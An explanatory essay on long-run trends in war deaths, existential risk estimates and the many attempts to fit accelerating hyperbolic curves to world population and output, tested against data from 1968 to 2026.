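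The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to dividing battle deaths by world population. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950 and has more than 8 billion now. The same number of battle deaths would therefore give a rate about 70% lower today, even if governments were just as willing to fight. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller instead divided the number of times states used force against each other by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. This rate tended to rise over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and fell only after the Cold War ended. He found no general decline in how deadly wars became once they started.

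His measure is better for judging whether states have become more peaceful, and Pinker's for judging the danger to an average person, which can fall because the population has grown or because most people live far from any war.

Some statistical work supports Pinker. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård also studied 95 wars between states in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), but they looked for a date when the whole distribution of battle deaths changed, not just its most extreme part. The most likely date was 1950, after which wars tended to be smaller. This result is partly compatible with Clauset's, because ordinary wars can become less deadly while the chance of an extremely large one remains uncertain.

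Conflict has become more common and more deadly since Pinker wrote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. They caused about 129,000 battle deaths, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide. This rate is higher than in most years since the Cold War, largely because of the war in Ukraine, but about a twentieth of the rate Pinker gives for the Korean War.

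Nuclear weapons may have caused some of the decline in battle deaths by making nuclear powers more afraid of fighting each other. If so, greater destructive capability reduced deaths in war for eight decades while making a far deadlier war possible. The decline would then be poor evidence that the danger of war had fallen.

### Whether power outruns restraint

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown faster than its wisdom. He first estimated the risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If these dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Ord put it at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

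There is no long historical record for dangers that people create, because most of them are less than a century old. Ord dated the start of this more dangerous period to the first atomic test in July 1945. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next century, mostly from engineered diseases and advanced AI. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, since even a war that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. These numbers are his judgements, not calculations from historical data.

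In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom argued that if anyone could have built an atomic bomb from household materials, a few people would have used one, and cities might not have survived.

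Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or an equally severe and lasting economic collapse. Muehlhauser had independently chosen 15% as the loss at which he would seriously worry that the gains since 1800 might be reversed. He multiplied the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 pandemic, 4.1%, by four and rounded down. He called the multiplier somewhat arbitrary, since no catastrophe in recorded history has killed that many people so quickly.

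Both arguments depend heavily on how many people it takes to cause great harm. As a hypothetical example, if nine governments could each cause a global catastrophe, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.9%. If 1,000 small groups gained the same ability, and each was ten times less likely to use it, the yearly risk would be about 9.5%, roughly ten times as high.

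No long-run series measures how many people it takes to cause mass deaths, and individual cases conflict. The American atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In 2018, a small team in Canada reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. An attack requires more than making a dangerous substance, and small groups have often failed at the other steps.

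The best objection to Ord and Bostrom is that people do more to restrain destructive power as it grows. Governments cut the world's nuclear warheads by more than 80% after 1986. More than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and almost all of them stopped. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built. Pinker added in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that advanced technology usually depends on large networks of cooperating people, who can notice and stop someone planning mass murder. The science that makes weapons more destructive can also improve defences, such as vaccines and disease monitoring. A rise in destructive power therefore does not prove that risk has risen.

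This objection weakens any claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but the record of restraint is short. If the chance of nuclear use had been 3.6% every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 5% chance of avoiding it for 81 years. The record is therefore strong evidence only against yearly risks higher than that. A yearly risk of 1% would be consistent with the record and would mean a 63% chance of at least one nuclear attack over a century.

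## Fitting one accelerating curve to population and output

Estimates of world population go back much further than most figures on health or income, and several researchers have tried to fit a single curve to the whole series. They start from the hyperbolic growth equation from the first section, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) with B above zero. Under this equation, y reaches infinity on a finite date.

A good fit would support the claim that growth has been faster than exponential. It would also make it easy to test whether the trend continues, because growth has to become faster and faster as the final date approaches.

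### Infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Doomsday* (1960). They collected 24 independent estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

Many animal populations follow a logistic curve, because crowding makes survival harder. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can escape this pattern because they communicate. People can form coalitions against hunger, disease and other hazards, and a larger coalition may protect its members better. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with population N:

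growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants, and 1/k plays the part of B. Solving the equation gives

N = K/(T − t)^k

where t is the current date, T is the date at which population becomes infinite and K is another constant. The best fit put K at 179 billion, k at 0.990 and T at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. With k so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

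The fitted date falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of several years. Given that margin, the researchers must have been joking when they named Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact day.

They took the fit itself more seriously. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a plausible figure of about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it reaches a single person only about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The equation therefore fails in the distant past as well as in the future.

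Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. In their view, people would run out of room rather than starve. They proposed holding population steady with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

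### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave a more exact explanation than coalitions for why a larger population should grow faster. A new kind of plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers use it or a million, and one farmer's use of the idea does not stop anyone else from using it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

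Kremer combined this with the Malthusian limit on income. In his simplest model, with the amount of land fixed, income per person y is

y = A·p^(α−1)

Here A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Because α is below 1, income falls as more people share the same land. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

1. Population rises until income is back at subsistence, so growth in p = growth in A ÷ (1 − α). If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
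2. Inventions come in proportion to population, so growth in A = g·p, where g measures how inventive each person is.
3. Together these give growth in p = [g/(1 − α)]·p.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster and colleagues had found.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. He found

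growth rate (% a year) ≈ 0.524 × population (billions)

A world of 1 billion people should therefore grow by about 0.5% a year, and a world of 3 billion by about 1.6%. The line explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, and it passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

The 92% depends heavily on the twentieth century, when growth rates were highest. Kremer's periods range from ten years to hundreds of thousands, and random shocks affect short periods more. When he gave longer periods more weight to allow for this, the coefficient hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 62%. Population growth had sped up long before industry. By his figures, it rose from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE to 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and to 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

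The oldest figures are very weak. Those for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who, as Hanson (2000) pointed out, cited no sources for them and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Most of the later ones come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted, in a passage that Roodman quotes, that they occasionally made up numbers.

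Deevey's figures matter little to the result, because the periods after 200 BCE alone give almost the same coefficient, 0.537. A more serious danger is that McEvedy and Jones had an accelerating curve in mind when they filled the gaps in their atlas. Kremer thought this unlikely because they seemed to believe that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, which would have biased their estimates against his model.

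He also looked for evidence that did not rely on a single world series. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off several populations from one another for more than 11,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the Americas. Kremer compiled these figures:

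| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |

By his account, technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. They had once made bone tools but lost the skill. On Flinders Island, much smaller than Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24.

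The comparison is ingenious because it avoids both the industrial revolution and the problem of two series that rise together. But it has only four or five cases, and a large continent has advantages besides more inventors, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate and more kinds of climate. The model also predicts the ranking better than the densities. When Kremer set it to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The match required population to raise growth about six times as strongly as it did in his world data.

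Kremer knew that his simplest equation implied an infinite population, but he expected rising income to prevent it. If population takes time to catch up with technology, income per person gradually rises, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children.

### Output with random shocks

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to gross world product (GWP) instead of population. GWP is the value of everything the world produces in a year, and Roodman thought it a better guide to the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, with an estimated GWP of $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019, with $73.6 trillion. Before 1800, the series mostly tracks population.

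The main advance was in how he treated chance. In a system where growth depends on size, a plague does more than lower output for a few years. It leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so the damage compounds. Kremer's statistical method treated each departure from the line as a separate error and ignored these later effects. Roodman devised his own equation, adapting models that economists had developed for share prices and interest rates:

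dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP. The first term is the accelerating growth from the earlier equation. The second, δ·Y, allows for steady losses such as worn-out buildings and forgotten skills. In the last term, dW is a small random step up or down, and σ sets the size of these steps.

Without the random steps, an economy that suffers steady losses shrinks towards nothing if it is below a critical size, because losses outweigh growth. If it is above that size, growth outweighs losses and output eventually becomes infinite. Random shocks can push an economy past the critical size in either direction, so chance affects when a take-off happens.

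Roodman chose the square-root form of the shocks mainly because it makes the equation solvable. This form also ties the size of the shocks to B, so he acknowledged that the fit might misjudge how random history was. He compared his method with Kremer's on 10,000 simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B. His method's estimates varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. But he had generated the histories with his own equation, so the test could not show whether the equation describes the real world.

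Roodman estimated B at 0.55 for the actual data, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. If B were 1, as in Kremer's population model, the growth rate would double too. The estimate is 11 standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth, so if the model and data are sound, exponential growth describes the past 12,000 years very poorly.

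Roodman then used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one economy's output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while others' had not by 5000 CE. The median date for infinite output was 1527. The actual record stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he started from the GWP of 2019 instead, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Under the fitted equation, the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

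The range of 16 years covers random shocks and errors in estimating the constants, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is a much larger source of doubt. Roodman offered the fit as an "outside view", a forecast based only on how often growth has changed in the past, and did not expect infinite output. He contrasted it with a forecast based on present conditions, in which population growth slows, poor countries finish catching up and the world economy settles at growth of 2.5% a year or less. He took the conflict as a sign that long-run growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output could either rise enormously or collapse.

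A simple calculation shows how far recent growth has fallen short of his curve. Without shocks or steady losses, the equation links the growth rate to the time left before infinity:

years left = 1/(B × growth rate)

In 2019, the median date for the curve to become infinite, 2047, was 28 years away. With B at 0.55, gross world product (GWP) should then have been growing by about 6.5% a year and should have risen 2.6-fold since 2000. By Roodman's figures, it had doubled since 2000, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

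The gap has widened since 2019. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year, including the pandemic recession, whereas the curve requires 8.7% by 2026. Growth of 3.7% in 2019 would have put the date of infinity at about 2068, and growth of 3% in 2026 puts it at about 2087. The date keeps receding because growth is no longer accelerating as the equation requires. When growth is steady, the formula always gives the same number of years left, so the date moves one year later each year.

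Roodman's model overestimates recent growth because it calculates growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for how fast the economy has been growing lately. The model allows for bad luck, and a few slow decades would not disprove it, but Roodman's own tests found that recent growth was persistently lower than the model predicted.

### A population curve that starts in 1700

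The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, returned to population with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential, at about 0.036% a year, so population took nearly 2,000 years to double. After that it accelerated slowly. He described both stages with one equation:

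dN/dt = N/T₀ + N²/C

The first term on the right gives exponential growth, with a time constant T₀ of 2,800 years. The second gives hyperbolic growth, and C sets its strength. The first term dominates until population is large enough for the second to exceed it. If this slow acceleration had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number, and population would not become infinite until 3130.

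By Yakovenko's account, the world switched around 1700 to a steeper curve of the same kind, which becomes infinite in 2030. This undermines the claim in *Doomsday* that Elizabeth I, using the population record of her time, would have missed 2026 by only 110 years. If she had fitted Yakovenko's equation to that record, she would have missed it by about 1,100 years.

Yakovenko attributed the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. He found that from 1700 to 2000 the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population, by about 18 parts per million for every extra billion people. That relationship is to be expected in the twentieth century, when billions of people burned coal and oil, but it does not explain the change around 1700. In the figures that Kremer used, world population rose by 290 million in the eighteenth century, and 170 million of that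 was in China, which had no coal-powered industry at the time. Historians usually credit China's growth to peace, newly farmed land and American crops such as maize and sweet potatoes.

To avoid infinite population, Yakovenko altered the formula for the hyperbola. A simplified version is

N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

When the final date T is far off, the constant τ has little effect and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. As T approaches, τ keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at C/τ and then falls. With C at 263 billion, τ at 32 years and T at 2030, the peak is about 8.2 billion, or 8.23 billion in his more exact version.

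The formula is symmetrical around 2030, so it makes population fall after the peak as fast as it rose before it. The data up to 2023 show no such fall, so the predicted decline comes entirely from the choice of formula. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the hyperbola differently, so that population levels off and stays high. Yakovenko rejected that version because it puts the largest yearly increase in population at the date of the singularity, whereas the actual yearly increase had peaked before 2000. This is a good objection to Kapitza's curve, but it does not show that population must decline.

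Yakovenko also argued that growth could not speed up forever because a society cannot change much faster than a human lifetime. The fastest growth rate on his curve, if sustained, would multiply population by about 2.7 in 64 years, which he noted is comparable with a human lifespan. This limit is a plausible reason for growth to stop accelerating, but it does little to show whether population will then stabilize or fall.

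### The slowdown since 1968

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after *Doomsday* appeared. The slowdown that followed did not show in the total population for a long time. The table compares actual population, in billions, with the curve in *Doomsday* and Yakovenko's two curves, all calculated from each paper's constants.

| Year | Actual population | *Doomsday* curve | Yakovenko, hyperbola | Yakovenko, with peak |
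|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 47 | 37 | 8.0 |

In 1990 there were still more people than von Foerster and colleagues had forecast, although the growth rate had been falling for two decades. Population had grown so fast after the Second World War that it ran ahead of their curve, so *Science* could publish articles titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who wrote the second, lists both in *Papers on World Population*. Total population was a misleading check on the forecast because it reflected past growth. The falling growth rate was already a clear sign that the forecast was failing. By 1990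 the *Doomsday* curve required growth of about 2.7% a year, and actual growth was under 2%.

The table also casts doubt on Yakovenko's claim that growth was hyperbolic until 2000. His plain hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for that year, which is 39% too high, and it was already more than 20% too high in 1950. The gap is hard to see in the graph he uses to demonstrate hyperbolic growth, which plots 1 divided by population in billions. In 2000 the hyperbola gives 0.12 on that scale and the true figure is 0.16, but the axis must reach about 1.7 to include the year 1700. His curve with a peak fits much better after 1980, but he chose its extra constant to fit those years.

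Kremer's line fails in the same way. At today's population it gives growth of more than 4% a year. The UN's 2024 projections put population at 8.23 billion in mid-2025 and 8.30 billion a year later, an increase of about 0.8%. On 13 November 2026, the date of the supposed doomsday, the world will have about 8.3 billion people and will be adding slightly fewer each year than it did in 1968.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to UN figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. This is almost exactly the halving von Foerster and colleagues had called for, but it happened without a worldwide control system. Some governments restricted births, most severely in China, but in most countries families chose to have fewer children. One explanation is that new technology made education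 more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. This fall in births, the last stage of the demographic transition, broke the loop in Kremer's model. World output was less affected because income per person kept rising.

The world's population has probably already exceeded Yakovenko's predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The UN projection passed that level in 2025. The World Bank figures, to which he fitted his curve, run slightly lower. They stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and, at an increase of about 70 million a year, would have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. These dates rest on projections, and an error of a few tens of millions could delay the crossing by some months. The growth rate is a firmer test of his curve, which allows growth of only about 0.4% in 2026, half the UN's figure.

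The predicted date of the peak cannot be tested until 2030, and Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* still gave that year in February 2026. In the 2025 paper he allowed that the decline might come a decade or two later, and argued that this would be tiny on the scale of human history. Such a delay may not matter to his broad point that hyperbolic growth has ended, but his formula does not allow for one that long.

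For population to peak in 2030, annual births would have to fall by roughly half within four years, from about 130 million to just over 60 million, the current number of deaths. On his curve, population then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year, which is even harder to believe. Even if annual deaths rose to 90 million as the population aged, births would have to average only about 15 million.

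The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It has moved the expected peak earlier in recent years as birth rates fell faster than it had assumed, so population may well stop growing before then.

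## One curve or several: tests of the fits

Accelerating curves failed to predict the slowdown since 1968, but one of them might still describe the thousands of years before it. If so, the industrial revolution was part of a much older trend. The main danger in judging this is overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to past data that it matches chance variation and predicts new data badly. Complicated formulas are most at risk, but even a simple one can overfit if the researcher chooses the start year, end date and axes after looking at the data.

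### How loosely the data fix the date

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted von Foerster's formula, N = K/(T − t)^k, to world population from year 0 to 1998. When they left every constant free, many different solutions fitted almost equally well, so they fixed T at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and estimated k for each date. According to Yakovenko, the estimates were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

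The date is hard to pin down because a change in k can offset a change in T. On this curve,

growth rate = k/(T − t)

A later T lowers the growth rate, and a larger k raises it again. The three fits give these growth rates, in per cent a year:

| Year | T = 2030, k = 0.88 | T = 2040, k = 1.01 | T = 2050, k = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1800 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1900 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
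| 1950 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 2000 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The three curves have almost the same growth rate in 1950, although the dates at which they become infinite differ by up to twenty years. Their growth rates differ clearly only towards 2000, when actual growth had already fallen to about 1.3% and none of the curves fitted.

Charts drawn with different end dates have all produced nearly straight lines, so a straight line does not settle the date either. Roodman plotted world output against the years left before 2047, with both axes logarithmic, and the points lay close to a straight line. Hanson had found a reasonably straight line with 2050 as the end date. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* plotted the economy's doubling time against years before 2020, an arbitrarily chosen date, and also found a nearly straight line.

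When Johansen and Sornette let T vary, a slightly extended formula gave 2078. They then added waves that shorten as T approaches, because similar waves appear in materials about to break and in some stock-market bubbles. The best fit with waves gave 2056, and another solution gave 2079. Adding the waves cut the typical error to about a quarter, which Johansen and Sornette took as strong support for the new formula.

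We would expect the formula with waves to have a smaller error, because it has seven constants and the formula without waves has four. Johansen and Sornette argued that three of the seven were not free, since their method calculated them after choosing the other four. But it calculated them from the same data, so they still helped the curve fit random variation.

Their final estimate of T was 2052, give or take ten years. To check it, they refitted the formula to eight versions of the data, most of them with a few early or late figures removed. Seven versions gave similar dates, as expected, since they shared most of their figures. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a clearly different result. It was the closest to a real forecast because it left out the most recent decades.

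Johansen and Sornette also fitted a more elaborate formula to two centuries of American share prices. It predicted that the Dow Jones index, then around 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 below 50,000. The forecast for 2020 was quite good for one made two decades ahead, but it required growth of only about 6% a year. Growth did not then accelerate to the roughly 16% a year needed to go from 40,000 to 100,000 in six years.

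They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They took the slowdown as a sign that a transition to a new regime had begun, because in their view friction and limited size prevent any real system from reaching infinity. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because both rising and falling growth would then support it.

### How early output is estimated

Johansen and Sornette thought it remarkable that their fits to population, world output and share prices gave about the same date. The agreement is weaker than it looks because they fixed the date by hand for world output, as they first had for population. They also fitted the logarithm of output rather than output itself, so similar exponents describe very different curves.

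Population and output are also not independent series for most of the period, because Roodman based his earliest output figure on population and an assumed subsistence income. With that method, a population estimate that is 50% too high makes the output estimate 50% too high as well.

AI Impacts reports that the growth rates of population and output both rose roughly in proportion to size. DeLong inferred much of his early output estimates from population, so the two results are largely the same finding before 1800. The output data add information mainly about the last two centuries, when income per person rose.

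The population figures are partly guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In Roodman's series, output doubled almost nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and between six and seven times from then to 2019. More than half of the doublings on his curve therefore fall in the period with the weakest evidence.

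### Roodman's test with earlier data

Roodman tested his equation by holding back data. He fitted it only to the figures up to 1700, then simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for other dates between 1600 and 2019, 14 in all, each time fitting the equation only to earlier figures.

A single result at the 95th percentile is only mildly surprising, since one that high would occur one time in twenty even if the equation were correct. The pattern across all 14 dates is better evidence against the equation. If it were correct, the results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and neighbouring dates would not tend to resemble each other. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and a correct equation would produce three such results in a row somewhere among the 14 only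 about 1% of the time.

The last four results, all for dates since 1990, were low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had probably broken with the past, and that his equation was not flexible enough to account for a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

A single shift to faster growth would produce these errors. A smoothly accelerating curve lags behind the data during the shift, then overshoots them once growth settles at its new rate.

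The test is harder to pass than Roodman's comparison of the whole record with simulations that began in 10,000 BCE. The actual record stayed near the middle of those simulations, but he had used the entire record, including the industrial revolution, to set the equation's constants. The simulations also varied so much that many very different records would have fallen among them.

### Hanson's growth modes

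Hanson's alternative is a series of exponential curves, each much steeper than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three growth modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% a year |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% a year |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% a year |

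The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is much shorter than any the world economy has had. In Hanson's model, one mode takes over from another gradually, and growth in the late twentieth century was still a mixture of farming and industry, so the model predicts that growth will keep rising towards 11.6% a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so the slowdown is a problem for Hanson's model as well as for Roodman's.

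Hanson used the past jumps to estimate the speed and timing of a further mode. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. At the industrial rate, eight doublings take about 50 years, so if the pattern held, a new mode would arrive within the century.

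This inference rests on only two earlier transitions. The rate for hunting also depends on population figures for the distant past that Hanson himself criticized for citing no sources. His estimate of the timing had changed as well. His earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), modelled the supply of and demand for investment and suggested that the world might switch to a faster mode in roughly a century and a half.

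A series of growth modes, like a single hyperbola, can imply infinite output in a finite time. Roodman pointed out that if a new mode doubled output every few days, the next could arrive within days or weeks and double output in seconds. Each mode would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. A model with steps instead of a smooth curve therefore still allows further acceleration, but it treats the industrial revolution as a change in how growth worked rather than an ordinary stretch of a long trend.

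### Garfinkel's test of the years before 1700

Garfinkel compared two accounts of economic growth. In one, the growth rate rose with the size of the economy, so it should have been increasing long before industrialization. In the other, growth changed once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, perhaps because some barrier to it was removed. Both accounts predict faster growth after 1800, so he concentrated on earlier years.

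He fitted the equation

growth rate = a·P^b

to estimates of population P, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. Here b has the same meaning as B in the growth equations, so a value of zero means exponential growth. He found that b was not clearly above zero until about 1750. For the data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

That range excludes 1, the value in Kremer's model, but includes zero, and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The population data for these years are therefore evidence against Kremer's exact rule, but are not enough to tell whether growth was exponential or accelerated more slowly than his model predicts.

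The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, as Kremer had done in one of his tests, b was above zero for most of the record, mainly because of a single growth figure for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that figure, b was again not clearly above zero until about the industrial revolution.

He used a simple example to show why the full record can mislead. Suppose population did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year. Growth would not have depended on size in either period. But population would have been small when growth was zero and larger when growth was 2%, so the regression would still give a b above zero. A high value of b for the whole record is therefore consistent with a single break.

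Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that estimate population from the number of human remains, charcoal and other finds dated to each period. Many of them show a burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a long period with little growth or a decline. Growth during the millennia that contain these bursts was often as fast as the usual estimates for the years from 1 to 1500. Garfinkel read these patterns from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that such data were useless for this question.

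His other reasons for favouring a break came from economic history. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain, yet Britain produced most of the important inventions of the industrial revolution. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that institutions can hold back growth for decades regardless of population size. Similar barriers could have held back every country before 1800 but only some afterwards.

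Garfinkel thought the evidence from before 1700 was too poor to favour steady acceleration, and that a single break was at least as consistent with it, though he did not claim to have proved that there was one. Karnofsky, whose arguments about future growth had relied partly on the long trend, replied in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, that acceleration was a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

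### Replies to Garfinkel

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong value of b. Any b above zero, even one well below 1, makes growth faster than exponential and the curve infinite at a finite date, so the main test should be whether b is above zero. Garfinkel accepted this. His regressions do test that, but his reading of the archaeological graphs mostly compared b = 0 with b = 1, which are far enough apart to look different on a rough graph.

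Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not said what kind of errors each account allowed. If a model is a curve plus unexplained error, any curve fits, because whatever the curve misses counts as error. Roodman joked that even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would fit. A model can fail a test only if it also specifies how the errors behave, for example that one error does not help to predict the next.

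If someone fitted world population with an S-curve that levels off in 1950, actual population would be above the curve in every later year. This run of errors in the same direction would show that the curve had the wrong shape. A hyperbola fitted to Garfinkel's example of a sudden jump to 2% growth would also leave runs of errors. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regressions too quickly. But Roodman's own test showed a run of high results in the nineteenth century and a run of low ones since 1990, so by this standard Roodman's curve also has the wrong shape.

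Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, objected that a model with several growth modes has more constants to adjust. A plain hyperbola has three constants (K, k and T). A model with three exponential modes has six (a starting level, three growth rates and two dates for the changes between modes). With twice as many constants, the model should fit better even if history contained no such modes.

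The extra constants also make any particular version of the model less likely in advance. For example, if a change of mode could have occurred in any of 100 centuries, each century starts with a 1% chance. Historical evidence can raise that chance, and Garfinkel thought it did, because hunting, farming and industrial societies worked so differently. Christiano replied that it was inconsistent to reject the old population figures as guesswork while relying on a traditional division of history that might be no better supported.

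He also used a calculation to argue that growth must have accelerated before 1700. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased about 13,000-fold over those 10,000 years. Starting from 4 million people, that gives 52 billion by year 0. The actual figure was perhaps 300 million, so earlier growth must have been slower.

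But the conclusion depends on the population in year 0, which is uncertain. If population only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years, or about 400 million people by year 0. That is close enough to the usual estimates that growth could have been steadily exponential. Christiano accepted that the figure for year 0 could be wrong by a factor of two, so he largely agreed with Garfinkel that data from these centuries could not settle the question.

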